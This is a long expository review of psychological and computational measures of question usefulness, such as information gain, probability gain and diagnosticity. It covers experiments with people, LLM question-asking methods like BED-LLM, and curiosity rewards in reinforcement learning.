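Ragni and colleagues' main finding is that people do not choose each card independently. In one experiment with 351 participants, the combinations chosen had an entropy of 2.8 bits. In 10,000 simulations of the experiment that picked each card independently at its observed rate, the entropy averaged 3.13 bits and never fell as low as 2.8. A model that gives each card its own probability of selection does not account for this by itself. Oaksford and Chater had suggested in 1994 that the choices are linked because people differ in how rare they think p and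 q are, which makes the values of the cards rise and fall together. This explanation correctly predicted the direction of the association for 19 of 24 pairs of cards. Ragni and colleagues did not test it against their data because it predicted only directions, not how often people choose each combination.

Their preferred theory is that intuition leads people to cards that match the rule and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples (Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*). Kellen and Klauer replied that the model is non-identifiable, meaning that different settings of its parameters make the same predictions, and that it often fails to account for the data. Their abstract, reproduced in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), concludes that the field is still far from narrowing down its theories.

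Oaksford and Chater's model explains why a choice that looks like an error could be a good one. It also predicted that people would choose differently when p and q became common, which theories of incomplete logic did not. Its quantitative fit is less impressive, because the probabilities, the rival hypothesis and the rate of exceptions have all been adjusted after the results were known. The task also does not favour information gain over other probabilistic measures, since Oaksford and Chater themselves say that the alternatives make similar predictions if p and q are rare. Participants never turn a card over, so their choices are evidence about which data they think relevant, but hardly any evidence about how much they want to know the answer.

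## Which measure of a good question people follow

The card task does not favour information gain over its rivals. To find out which measure people follow, experimenters need questions that the measures rank differently.

### The rival measures

Psychologists often compare the measures using a task set on an imaginary planet, Vuma, home to two species of invisible creature, gloms and fizos. The participant meets a creature and asks about its habits to work out its species. Suppose 70% of the creatures are gloms, 10% of gloms and 90% of fizos wear a hula hoop, and 30% of gloms and 50% of fizos drink iced tea.

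Probability gain, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron proposed in 1981, is the rise in the chance of a correct guess:

probability gain = Σ P(*a*) × [highest P(*h* | *a*)] − [highest P(*h*)]

A person who asks nothing guesses "glom" and is right 70% of the time. A person who asks about the hoop guesses "fizo" after a "yes" and "glom" after a "no", and is right 90% of the time, so that question's probability gain is 0.2. The question about tea has no probability gain, because "glom" is the better guess after either answer.

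Impact is the average distance that an answer moves the inquirer's beliefs:

impact = Σ P(*a*) × [average over *h* of |P(*h* | *a*) − P(*h*)|]

Bayesian diagnosticity applies when there are two hypotheses, and it goes back to I. J. Good's likelihood ratios. For each answer one divides the larger of its two probabilities by the smaller:

diagnosticity = Σ P(*a*) × [larger of P(*a* | *h*₁)/P(*a* | *h*₂) and P(*a* | *h*₂)/P(*a* | *h*₁)]

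Some researchers average the logarithms of the ratios instead.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Probability gain | Impact | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you wear a hula hoop?" | 0.456 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 9.0 |
| "Do you drink iced tea?" | 0.026 | 0 | 0.084 | 1.5 |

All four measures favour the question about the hoop, so an experiment that offered these two questions would not show which measure people use.

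### Why the early experiments settled so little

Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, recalculated published experiments under each measure and found that in most of them the measures favored the same questions. In one study on Vuma, 196 of 199 people chose a question with high diagnosticity. The experimenters took this as evidence that people follow diagnosticity, but those questions also scored higher on the other measures.

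In a study of medical tests by Baron and two colleagues, participants rated how useful various tests would be for telling three diseases apart. They gave up to 48 points out of 100 to tests that could not improve the chance of a correct diagnosis, which Baron's group called "information bias". Most of those tests do have some information gain and some impact, so the bias largely disappears if either is the right standard. Across the three experiments, participants' ratings correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94 with each of the three measures, and no measure consistently had the highest correlation.

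The measures do disagree, though. Nelson simulated creatures with random habits and found that at least two measures favored different questions in 7% of cases when there were two questions to choose from, and in more than 99% when there were fifteen. He then used a computer search to find the strongest disagreements. Diagnosticity did badly because it is infinite whenever some answer would rule out a hypothesis, however rare that answer is. To show that this matters outside a simulation, he recorded the features of about 500 people walking across a university campus. None of the men wore a skirt or dress, so asking whether a passer-by is wearing one has infinite diagnosticity for their sex. But it raises the chance of guessing their sex correctly only from 51% to 52%, while asking about hair length raises it to 93%.

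Diagnosticity can also be insensitive to the prior. If 10% of gloms and 90% of fizos have some habit, asking about it has a diagnosticity of 9 even when only one creature in a million is a fizo and the rest are gloms. The measure has no standard definition for three or more hypotheses.

Nelson then asked students to rank four questions about a version of Vuma where half the creatures were gloms and half were fizos. The hoop question had infinite diagnosticity because 99% of gloms and all fizos wore a hoop, so a creature without one had to be a glom. Yet the question would gain only 0.01 bits on average. Of 148 students, 32% ranked the questions exactly by information gain and 27% exactly by probability gain. Nobody ranked them by diagnosticity or its logarithm. The test couldn't separate probability gain from impact, because the two measures are identical when there are two equally likely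 hypotheses.

### One look at a plankton

*Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate the remaining measures. A computer searched for the probabilities at which two measures disagreed most strongly, and 129 students then learned those probabilities by practice. On each trial a student classified a picture of a plankton as species A or species B, then saw a smiling or frowning face as feedback. The two species differed only in how often they had certain features, such as a yellow eye. Students practiced until their answers were nearly the best possible. Of the 129, 113 reached that level, after a median of 690 to 1,082 trials depending on the condition. These students then classified 101 more specimens with the features hidden, and could uncover only one feature of each.

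In the first condition, 70% of specimens belonged to species A. Feature F appeared only in species B, in 24% of specimens, and feature G appeared only in species A, in 57% of specimens.

| | Look at F | Look at G |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming certain of the species | 0.072 | 0.399 |
| Chance of a correct guess after looking | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Probability gain | 0.072 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.135 | 0.280 |
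| Impact | 0.101 | 0.239 |

Without looking, the best guess is A. G turns up in 0.7 × 0.57, or 40%, of specimens, and finding it makes A certain. If G is missing, the two species are almost equally likely, and A is still as good a guess as B. So checking for G often removes all doubt but never improves the guess. F turns up in only 0.3 × 0.24, or 7%, of specimens, but whenever it does, the student switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

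In this condition, 82% of students looked at F more often than G, and the median student chose F on 97% of trials. The other conditions tested different measures against each other. The last tested all three measures against a simple rule of picking the feature most likely to give certainty.

| Condition | F scores higher on | G scores higher on | Preferred F after practice | Preferred F when told the probabilities |
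|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability gain | Information gain, impact, chance of certainty | 82% | 27% |
| 2 | Probability gain | Information gain, impact, chance of certainty | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | Probability gain, information gain, chance of certainty | Impact | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | Probability gain, information gain, impact | Chance of certainty | 97% | 58% |

The last column comes from a questionnaire about Vuma that used the same probabilities but stated them as percentages. The students answered it right after the plankton task, and another 85 students took only a written test. In the first two conditions the preference reversed, and most people favoured the feature with the higher information gain. The last two results could be due to chance. A student's preference in the plankton task did not predict their preference on paper.

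One reason may be that people shown percentages take a shortcut and pick the feature whose two percentages differ most, which Nelson had shown is equivalent to maximising impact. In the first condition the difference is 57 points for G and 24 for F, so the shortcut favours G. But it also favours G in the third condition, where 65% chose F. Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022) report in *What Makes a Good Query?* that in later work the share of people who followed probability gain ranged from about 20% to about 90%, depending on whether the experimenters used words and numbers or various pictures of frequencies.

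The results after practice are strong evidence about one situation, in which someone gets one look and must then guess. Probability gain is by definition the best standard there if all correct guesses are worth the same. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. In the first condition, a student who could see both features needed only F to choose the best answer, which was B when F was present and A otherwise. Hundreds of trials could therefore have trained students to attend to F. Nelson and colleagues found from errors, interviews and a separate test that students had learned how the features combined, but people can know about a feature and still be out of the habit of looking at it.

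A follow-up bears more directly on curiosity. Species A and B were equally common. Feature F appeared in half of species B and never in A, while feature G appeared in 25% of A and 75% of B. Both features raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 75%, but F gains 0.31 bits and G gains 0.19, and only F can make the student certain. Students could therefore get more information without losing accuracy by choosing F. Of 22 students, 12 preferred F, about what chance would produce. In another variant, where G offered more information and a chance of certainty but F led to better guesses, 6 of 20 students chose G. That was the only design in which more than a handful of students gave up accuracy.

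### When more questions follow

The plankton result would be a poor guide to what people do in Twenty Questions, where a player identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. As the eight boxes showed, every yes-or-no question about equally likely items adds the same amount to the chance of a correct single guess, so someone who followed probability gain would have no reason to prefer questions that split the items in half. Yet many players do ask such questions, and Meder and colleagues cite several studies in which the habit grows with age. A question's information gain in this game depends only on how evenly it splits the items, so a player who aims for an even split will choose the question with the most information gain without computing an entropy.

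In *Why is Toma late to school again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu tested five-year-olds with a storybook about a monster named Toma. The book gave the reason he had been late on each of several days. When Toma was late again, two of his friends competed to find out why, with one question each. One asked about a group of reasons ("were you late because you could not find something?") and the other about a single reason. The child had to say which friend would find out first.

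| Past reasons for being late | Gain from asking about a group (bits) | Gain from asking about one reason (bits) | Children who picked the more informative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasons, one day each | 1.00 (covers 3 of 6 days) | 0.65 (1 of 6) | 70% of 30 |
| One reason on five days, three others on one day each | 0.81 (2 of 8) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 73% of 30 |
| The same | 0.81 (6 of 8) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 70% of 54 |
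| One reason on three days, seven others on one day each | 0.97 (4 of 10) | 0.88 (3 of 10) | 72% of 54 |

The designs rule out some simpler strategies. Children who always preferred questions about groups would have failed in the second and third designs. Those who chose the question more likely to get a "yes" would have failed in the third, and those who asked about the most common reason would have failed in the fourth.

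Ruggeri and colleagues write that probability gain would have predicted the same choices, but by the definition above it predicts no preference. A truthful yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess by the probability of the most likely reason on the side that doesn't contain the overall favourite. In each of the four designs, that probability is one day out of six, eight or ten, whichever question the friend asks. The children's choices therefore count against probability gain as the measure they used, but they don't distinguish information gain from impact, which also depends only on how close the split is to even. The children were also judging a race that could take several questions, where it makes sense to value information that doesn't improve the next guess.

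A further experiment with 100 children aged three to five added a second round. In the first round, 66% of the older half and 50% of the younger half picked the more informative question. Those who succeeded were told that the answer was "no" and chose again based on the remaining reasons. Of these children, 69% picked the better question again, even when it had changed from one about a group of reasons to one about a single reason, or the reverse.

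Children and adults seem to look only one question ahead. Meder and colleagues describe a version of the game with twelve monsters where asking about colour or shape gains the same amount of information, but starting with colour leaves better questions for later. Players showed very little sensitivity to this difference. In a classification task by Meier and Blair, people did learn to start with the feature that was best in the long run, though often only after dozens or hundreds of trials.

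Information gain also does well in tasks with many more hypotheses. In *Active inference in concept learning*, Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan showed 29 students a few numbers that fitted a hidden rule and let them test one more. After 81, 25, 4 and 36, the most informative tests were other square numbers, and 20 students chose one. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the most informative tests were numbers just outside that range, and most students chose those. The first result is weaker than it seems, because someone who only wanted to confirm a guess would also test another square. The predictions also depended heavily on the model of students' beliefs, and with an earlier model, information gain predicted their questions poorly.

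Causal learning is a natural place to study information-seeking because watching is often not enough to identify causes. In one example, three aliens, A, B and C, usually think the same thing. Thoughts may pass from A to B and on to C, or from B to both A and C. An experimenter who plants a thought in A and sees whether B picks it up gains 1 bit. Planting one in C gains nothing, because C passes thoughts to nobody in either case. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, used tasks of this kind with two possible networks in one version and 18 in another. Participants had some success at telling networks apart by watching, and did much better once they could intervene. Steyvers and colleagues modelled their choice of intervention as maximising expected information gain. With only two networks, an intervention that identifies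 the right one is also best by probability gain and impact, so the version with 18 is a better test of which measure people follow.

### A family of entropies

Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, argue that the contest between information gain and probability gain is partly an illusion, because each is the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. They take up a formula that Sharma and Mittal published in 1975:

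H = [1 − (Σ P(*h*)^*r*)^((*t* − 1)/(*r* − 1))] / (*t* − 1)

The formula has two adjustable numbers, the order *r* and the degree *t*. Where it would divide by zero, one takes its limit. With *r* = *t* = 1, the formula gives Shannon's entropy, and the expected fall in entropy is information gain. With *t* = 2, as *r* goes to infinity, it gives 1 minus the highest probability, which is the chance of guessing wrong, and the expected fall in that chance is probability gain. With *r* = 0 and *t* = 1, it gives the logarithm of the number of hypotheses still possible, so a question has value only if it might rule out a hypothesis, much as Popper recommended. Impact is not in the family because it measures how far beliefs move from where they started.

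The order of an entropy measure determines how much the less likely hypotheses count. Crupi and colleagues ask which leaves a doctor more uncertain about three possible viruses: probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, or of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Shannon's entropy is higher for the second set (1.18 bits against 1.12), but the chance of guessing wrong is higher for the first (0.51 against 0.30).

The degree matters most in Twenty Questions, because the order drops out of the formula when all the hypotheses are equally likely. At a degree of 2, every yes-or-no question has the same value, and at lower degrees the best question splits the hypotheses evenly. The plankton results constrain the order instead. With the degree held at 2, F beats G in the first condition only if the order is above about 3.4.

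So a single measure is compatible with both kinds of experiment. An order of 4 and a degree of 1.6, for example, favour the majority's choice in the first plankton condition and in all four storybook designs. Crupi and colleagues present this kind of unification as an advantage of the framework. But the only basis for choosing 4 and 1.6 is that they fit people's choices, and some of the margins are very small. No single setting can explain the first plankton condition in both formats, since students saw the same probabilities in practice and on paper and made opposite choices. Allowing the order to change with the format would fit the data, but it would explain the result only if the theory gave a reason, in advance, why practice should make people disregard unlikely hypotheses.

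Some settings of the order and degree give a question a negative expected value, which can never happen with Shannon's entropy. Meder and colleagues suggest that this might describe people who would rather not know something, such as whether they carry the gene for a disease. If the order is very high and the degree is 1, looking at G in the first plankton condition is worth −0.09 bits, so a student who followed that measure would rather see nothing. The students always had to choose between two features, so the experiment could not show whether any of them would have preferred to see neither.

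### Helpful answers in conversation

All of these measures average over the possible answers before one is given. In conversation people also judge the answers they get, and the measures differ more on those judgments. For *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, Warstadt and Agha wrote 150 short dialogues, each with a background story, a yes-or-no question and a reply. One group of participants estimated the probability of "yes" before the reply, another estimated it afterwards, and a third rated how helpful the reply was. Warstadt and Agha dropped 32 dialogues on which the raters disagreed widely, then compared the helpfulness ratings with several measures.

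| Measure of a single reply | Rank correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.34 |
| KL divergence from prior to posterior (rescaled) | 0.37 |
| Difference between prior and posterior | 0.54 |
| Posterior probability of "yes" | 0.57 |

With two hypotheses, the third measure is the impact of a single answer. The fourth measure did well partly because every reply in the materials either favoured "yes" or was neutral.

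The fall in entropy fails as a measure of helpfulness because a helpful answer can leave people less certain. In one story, a burglar thinks a house is empty, and participants put the chance that someone is inside at 12%. His accomplice then says he heard voices, and the chance rises to 60%. The burglar is now less certain, so entropy rises by 0.43 bits, yet participants rated the reply 0.96 out of 1 for helpfulness. The KL divergence handles this case well but undervalues answers that confirm what people already thought likely. In another story, participants thought it 71% likely that a friend had won the lead role in a school play, and 99% likely after learning that he had. The rescaled KL divergence is 0.65 for that reply and 0.88 for the accomplice's, yet participants gave the reply about the play the highest possible rating.

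## Where questions and hypotheses come from

Expected information gain ranks a list of questions by how well their answers would distinguish between a list of hypotheses. In most of the experiments described so far, participants received both lists, such as two features to look at and two species of plankton to tell apart. Coenen and colleagues object that real inquiry usually starts with neither. Three of their nine open problems concern how people come up with hypotheses, how they come up with candidate questions, and which answers they expect.

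### Lists too long to search

Even a well-defined problem can have a huge number of hypotheses. Two variables can form 3 causal networks, since either may cause the other or neither may. Three variables can form 25, four can form 543 and five can form 29,281. Probably no one updates thousands of probabilities after each observation. In the experiment with mind-reading aliens, Steyvers and his co-workers found that a model that included every possible network predicted people's choices poorly. A model predicted them well when it included only a person's favourite network, simpler versions of that network and a network with no links.

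Coenen and colleagues describe a model called HyGene of how people might arrive at a short list of hypotheses. In this model, people recall explanations that fitted similar data in the past, as many as working memory can hold, and discard those that contradict the present data. But people sometimes consider only one hypothesis, and then the formula can't explain which test they choose. In another of Wason's puzzles, participants learn that the sequence 2-4-6 obeys a hidden rule and propose other sequences to find out what the rule is. Many settle at once on "even numbers increasing by 2" and try 4-6-8. If they consider no other rule, the entropy of their beliefs is zero, so every test has an expected gain of zero.

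The list of possible questions is also endless. A child who asks "can ducks fly?" could also have asked whether a duck's weight in kilograms is less than ten times the square root of seven. Information gain could score both questions, but it doesn't explain why only one comes to mind.

Expected information gain is also hard to calculate when the asker doesn't know the possible answers. Any photograph or drawing of a cat would answer "what does a cat look like?", but someone who has never seen a cat cannot average over the possible pictures. A person can also ask where raccoons sleep without having any candidate places in mind. Coenen and colleagues suggest that people notice such a gap through general knowledge. Raccoons are mammals and mammals sleep, so there must be an answer. This explanation is closer to Loewenstein's information gap than to a fall in entropy.

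### Asking anything about a hidden board

*Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) used a version of Battleship to test how good people's own questions are. Three ships, coloured blue, red and purple, lie on a grid of 36 tiles. Each is one tile wide and two to four tiles long, and there are about 1.6 million possible boards. Forty people saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. Each question had to be answerable with a single word, number or coordinate, and people could not combine two questions into one.

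The experimenters translated each question by hand into a short computer function that takes a board and returns the answer. Running the function on every board that was still possible gives the probability of each answer, from which the expected information gain can be calculated. Before any tile is uncovered, the three possible lengths of a ship are equally likely under the model, so "Is the blue ship 3 tiles long?" gains 0.92 bits and "How many tiles is the blue ship?" gains 1.58. Asking for the location of the blue ship's top left tile can gain up to 5.13 bits, because there are 35 possible answers. Asking for the location of any one blue tile is less efficient, since part of the answer depends on which tile the respondent picks.

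Of the 720 questions, 605 were usable. They took 139 different forms, and only 13% simply asked what was at a particular tile. These tile questions had an average information gain of 0.75 bits, compared with 1.26 bits for the rest. People also adapted their questions to the board. When Rothe and colleagues shuffled the questions among the boards 100 times, the average gain was lower every time.

But people rarely asked the best questions. On all 18 boards, the most common information gain was well below that of the best question anyone asked. The correlation between a question's gain and how often people asked it was only 0.16. On one board, four people asked for the top left tile of the purple ship, a question the researchers had not thought of.

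In a second experiment, 45 people ranked six of these questions for each board, and their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with information gain. The number of people who had thought of each of the six questions had a correlation of −0.04 with information gain. A third experiment gave people the answer and paid them for correctly guessing the remaining tiles, and the correlation between rankings and information gain was 0.87.

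Rothe and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a good question but have difficulty inventing one, though this probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. In the second experiment, they chose each set of six questions for people to rank so that the questions differed widely in gain and popularity, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The first experiment also paid a bonus for any valid question, however uninformative. They reply that the second experiment offered no reward for good rankings either, but inventing a question takes more effort than ranking six.

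The rankings also gave some support to value of information over information gain. The researchers measured a question's value by how many more tiles it would help a player colour correctly. This measure predicted individual choices better than information gain did for 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third.

### Questions as programs

If a question is a small program, inventing one means searching through possible programs. Rothe and colleagues outline a generator that does this with a grammar, a set of rules for combining parts. The parts include the size of a ship and the colour of a tile, and the rules combine them through logic, arithmetic and set operations. Comparing the sizes of two ships, for example, yields "Are the blue and red ships the same size?" The generator can produce informative questions for new boards, but researchers have to design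 the parts for each new subject.

Choosing questions only for their information gain would produce some strange ones. A player could ask for the size of the blue ship, plus ten times the size of the red one, plus a hundred times the size of the purple one. The answer is a single number that reveals all three sizes, so on an untouched board the question gains 4.75 bits. People don't ask questions like this, so the generator also estimates how likely a person is to ask each one.

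*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), by Gabriel Grand and three colleagues, describes a model that draws a limited number of questions from a general source, scores them and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. The hypothesis is that this process will produce human-like questions without being fitted to human data. Limited sampling could explain why people ask decent questions but seldom the best ones. If one candidate in twenty is excellent, someone who thinks of three has only a 14% chance of coming up with an excellent one, but may still recognise one on somebody else's list.

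### A language model that fills in both lists

A language model can supply both questions and hypotheses in ordinary words, without a grammar. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used one to play Twenty Questions. The name combines Bayesian experimental design with large language models. Suppose the game is to identify a famous person, and the answers so far are that the person was born in the 20th century and is male. The program then takes these steps:

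1. It prompts the language model for a varied batch of people who fit the answers. It checks each name against every earlier answer, discards those that conflict, and gives the remaining names equal probability.
2. It prompts the model for several questions that would divide these names roughly in half.
3. For each name and each question, it tells the model who the person is and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word.
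4. From these probabilities it calculates each question's expected information gain as BALD does, by subtracting the noise from the entropy of the answer.
5. It asks the question with the highest gain, adds the answer to the record and starts again, keeping the names that still fit.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate step 4 with the following figures.

| Candidate question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy once the person is known (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
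|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal fails as the blurred photograph did, because its answer is nearly all noise.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things. The questioning model did not have the list of targets. The table averages the success rates over all 18 combinations of model and target set. The last four rows each show results with one part of the method changed.

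| Method | Games won |
|---|---|
| Prompt the model for its next question | 30% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 40% |
| Choose the question that splits the sampled names most evenly | 55% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM without subtracting the noise | 58% |
| BED-LLM with the model judging which question is most informative | 39% |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty measured over names instead of answers | 42% |
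| BED-LLM without checking names against earlier answers | 27% |

People in the experiments ranked questions well once they had a list, but the models in the sixth row did much worse than the formula when choosing from the same kind of list.

Success was lowest for the miscellaneous things, at 26% to 64% depending on the model, compared with 63% to 95% for animals. In every category, the program can separate only the hypotheses that the language model generates. It replaces the full list with a sample, much as HyGene does, and if the right answer is missing, the best question may only separate wrong answers from each other. The entropy also depends partly on the size of the sample. Fifteen equally likely names have 3.9 bits of entropy, however many famous people fit the clues.

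In a second test, the program could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a person's taste in films, and then recommended ten films. A language model played the person, using one of 200 written profiles. It rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those of the directly prompted model. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve on direct prompting. These results come from simulated people, but BED-LLM's advantage persisted in both tasks when a different language model gave the answers.

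### Probabilities that do not fit together

Lindley's formulas are interchangeable because of Bayes' rule, which a language model's probabilities need not obey. One can ask a model for a name and then for the probability of a "yes" given that name, or for the probability of a "yes" and then for a name given the answer. Bayes' rule requires both orders to imply the same probability for every pair of name and answer, but Choudhury and colleagues report that in general they don't. The model therefore has no single expected information gain for a question, and the designer has to choose which of its outputs to rely on.

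They recommend measuring uncertainty over whichever is simpler, the answers or the hypotheses. In Twenty Questions that means the answers, since a model can give a sensible probability for "yes" more easily than for every name in the world. When they asked a model for 200 names that fitted two clues, most of the responses repeated the names of a few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Measuring uncertainty over the names reduced the success rate from 71% to 42%.

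The models also made suggestions that contradicted what they had been told. After learning that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini suggested fifteen people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Such errors became more common as the games went on. Without the check that removes them, the method based its calculations on inconsistent suggestions and won 27% of games, compared with 30% for direct prompting, which involves no calculation.

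What counts as a hypothesis also matters. Suppose a program asks questions to find out what code a user wants. Many pieces of code do the same thing, so uncertainty about the text may be large even when there is little doubt about what the code should do. Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty over the code's output rather than its text.

### Informative questions and wasted answers

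Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) returned to Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, using a two-player version. The Captain can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots at a 64-tile grid. The Spotter, who can see the ships, answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games, and language models then played the same roles.

For the models, the researchers generated up to ten candidate questions at a time, turned each into a Python program and ran it on a sample of boards consistent with the game so far. They assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, as with the 90% witness, so no question could gain more than 0.531 bits. Choosing the best candidate raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits and brought it to as much as 94% of that limit. It also nearly eliminated questions that could reveal nothing new, which had made up 18.5% of questions from one weaker model,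 Llama-4-Scout, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o.

Better questions barely improved the two models' play, raising their scores by less than 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines accuracy with the share of ship tiles found. The models had the information but did not use it to choose good shots. When software also used the sampled boards to pick the shots and to decide when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, and its win rate in comparisons with human players on the same boards rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5, a much stronger model, in 67% of comparisons at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from the help with questions or shots. The researchers could write the software that samples boards because Battleship has simple, known rules, but most inquiries do not come with such a sampler.

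Newer models differ in how well they ask questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026), models with stronger reasoning gained more information per turn, won more often and needed fewer turns. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) allows exactly as many yes-or-no questions as perfect halving would require, which is 10 for 1,024 documents. GPT-5.6 Sol received a "yes" 49% of the time, or 1.000 bits per question, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41%, or 0.977 bits. Claude Opus 5 asked narrower questions and received a "yes" only 22% of the time, or 0.760 bits, which would leave about five candidates after 10 questions. These figures are upper limits on the information gained, because a model that kept repeating one well-balanced question would also get a perfect score.

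Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, separated asking questions from using the answers to identify the target. In Twenty Questions, models whose questions were about equally informative still differed considerably in how often they found the target. The researchers then gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers, and the stronger models identified the target more reliably.

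They also tested whether models can tell how much information is missing from puzzles that lack one or more facts needed for the solution. In the logic puzzles, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of cases, and telling the models how many were missing helped only a little. When the models could ask for one fact at a time, they often stopped before they had enough to determine the answer.

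## Prediction error, learning progress and information gain as signals of curiosity

A baby on a play mat, or a robot in an unfamiliar room, usually has no list of questions whose expected gains it could compare. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, use information gain as a reward instead. The program acts, observes the result, and receives a reward based on how much it learned. This reward is called intrinsic because it doesn't depend on an outside goal such as food or points.

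Scoring experiences afterwards also helps when rewards are delayed. A reinforcement learner can credit a reward to the actions that led up to it, so it can learn to walk down a dull corridor to reach a room full of new things. A greedy inquirer, which considers only the next step, would never enter the corridor because that step reveals nothing.

### Three scores for one toss of a coin

Suppose an agent observes an outcome *o*. Its model gave *o* the probability P_old(*o*) beforehand and would give it P_new(*o*) after learning from it. The agent could score the experience in three ways:

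prediction error = log₂(1 / P_old(*o*))

learning progress = log₂(P_new(*o*) / P_old(*o*))

information gain = Σ P(*h* | *o*) × log₂(P(*h* | *o*) / P(*h*))

Prediction error in this form, also called surprise, is large when the outcome seemed unlikely. Many programs instead use the squared distance between prediction and observation. Learning progress is how much learning reduces the surprise of that same outcome. Information gain is the KL divergence for the outcome that occurred.

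A coin of unknown bias shows how prediction error, learning progress and information gain differ. Suppose an agent starts out thinking every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after a first toss of heads.

| Toss | Prediction error (bits) | Learning progress (bits) | Information gain about the bias (bits) |
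|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.415 | 0.279 |
| 11th, after 5 heads and 5 tails | 1 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| 101st, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

By the 101st toss the agent knows the coin is nearly fair and has almost nothing left to learn, yet that toss is as surprising as the first. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general rule that expected surprise equals expected information gain plus noise, which is Lindley's third formula rearranged. On the first toss the noise is 0.721 bits, and on the 101st it is 0.993. Averaged over coins of every bias, 1,000 tosses produce about 726 bits of surprise, of which only 4.4 are information about the coin.

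An agent that rewards itself for surprise has no reason to stop tossing a coin, because it cannot predict the result. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, a name that Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, take from a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues. Static on a television is endlessly surprising, so the agent may sit in front of it, or keep pressing the button that turns it on, instead of exploring. Programmers still use prediction error because it is easy to compute. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, combine it with a bonus for rarely visited situations, so the reward shrinks in situations the agent has often visited.

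Information gain avoids the trap only if the hypotheses are about something that lasts. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that is uncertain how a fair die has just landed. Looking at the die gains log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, however often the agent has thrown it. Looking at the same coin gains 0.007 bits for an agent uncertain about its bias and 1 bit for an agent uncertain about which side is up.

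### From surprise to progress

In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built prediction error into a learning program as a signal of curiosity. One neural network, the world model, learned to predict what the program would observe next. A second network, the controller, chose the actions and earned a reward in proportion to the world model's errors. The idea was that the model would improve wherever the controller took it, the reward there would shrink, and the controller would move on.

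Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that a controller rewarded for its world model's prediction errors keeps receiving rewards where the environment is random, even though the model cannot be expected to improve there. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead. Another network learned how unreliable the world model was in each situation, and the controller was rewarded according to the change in that estimate after each experience. He trained the controller with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action in each situation leads to.

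He tested the program in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the program explored at random. The program found the states where its predictions could still improve, whereas random exploration spent much of its time elsewhere.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, rewarded an agent for information gain. The agent counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and used the frequencies as estimates of the true probabilities. Its reward was how much each new observation changed these estimates. They tried three measures of the change: the sum of the absolute differences, the absolute change in entropy, and the KL divergence.

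In the small test world, nine of the ten states were perfectly predictable. In those nine, nine of the ten actions left the agent where it was, and the tenth moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to one of the ten states at random, so nearly everything there was to learn was in that state. After 1,024 actions, the curious agent's estimates were worse than those of random search, with a total KL divergence from the truth of 68 compared with 3. After 262,144 actions, they were better, at 0.35 compared with 1.07. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent needed 26 million actions to get close to the true probabilities, and random search needed 1.6 billion.

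These results show that looking for information is useful, but they do not favour information gain over surprise. The only unpredictable state was also the only one worth studying, so an agent that sought surprise would have gone there too.

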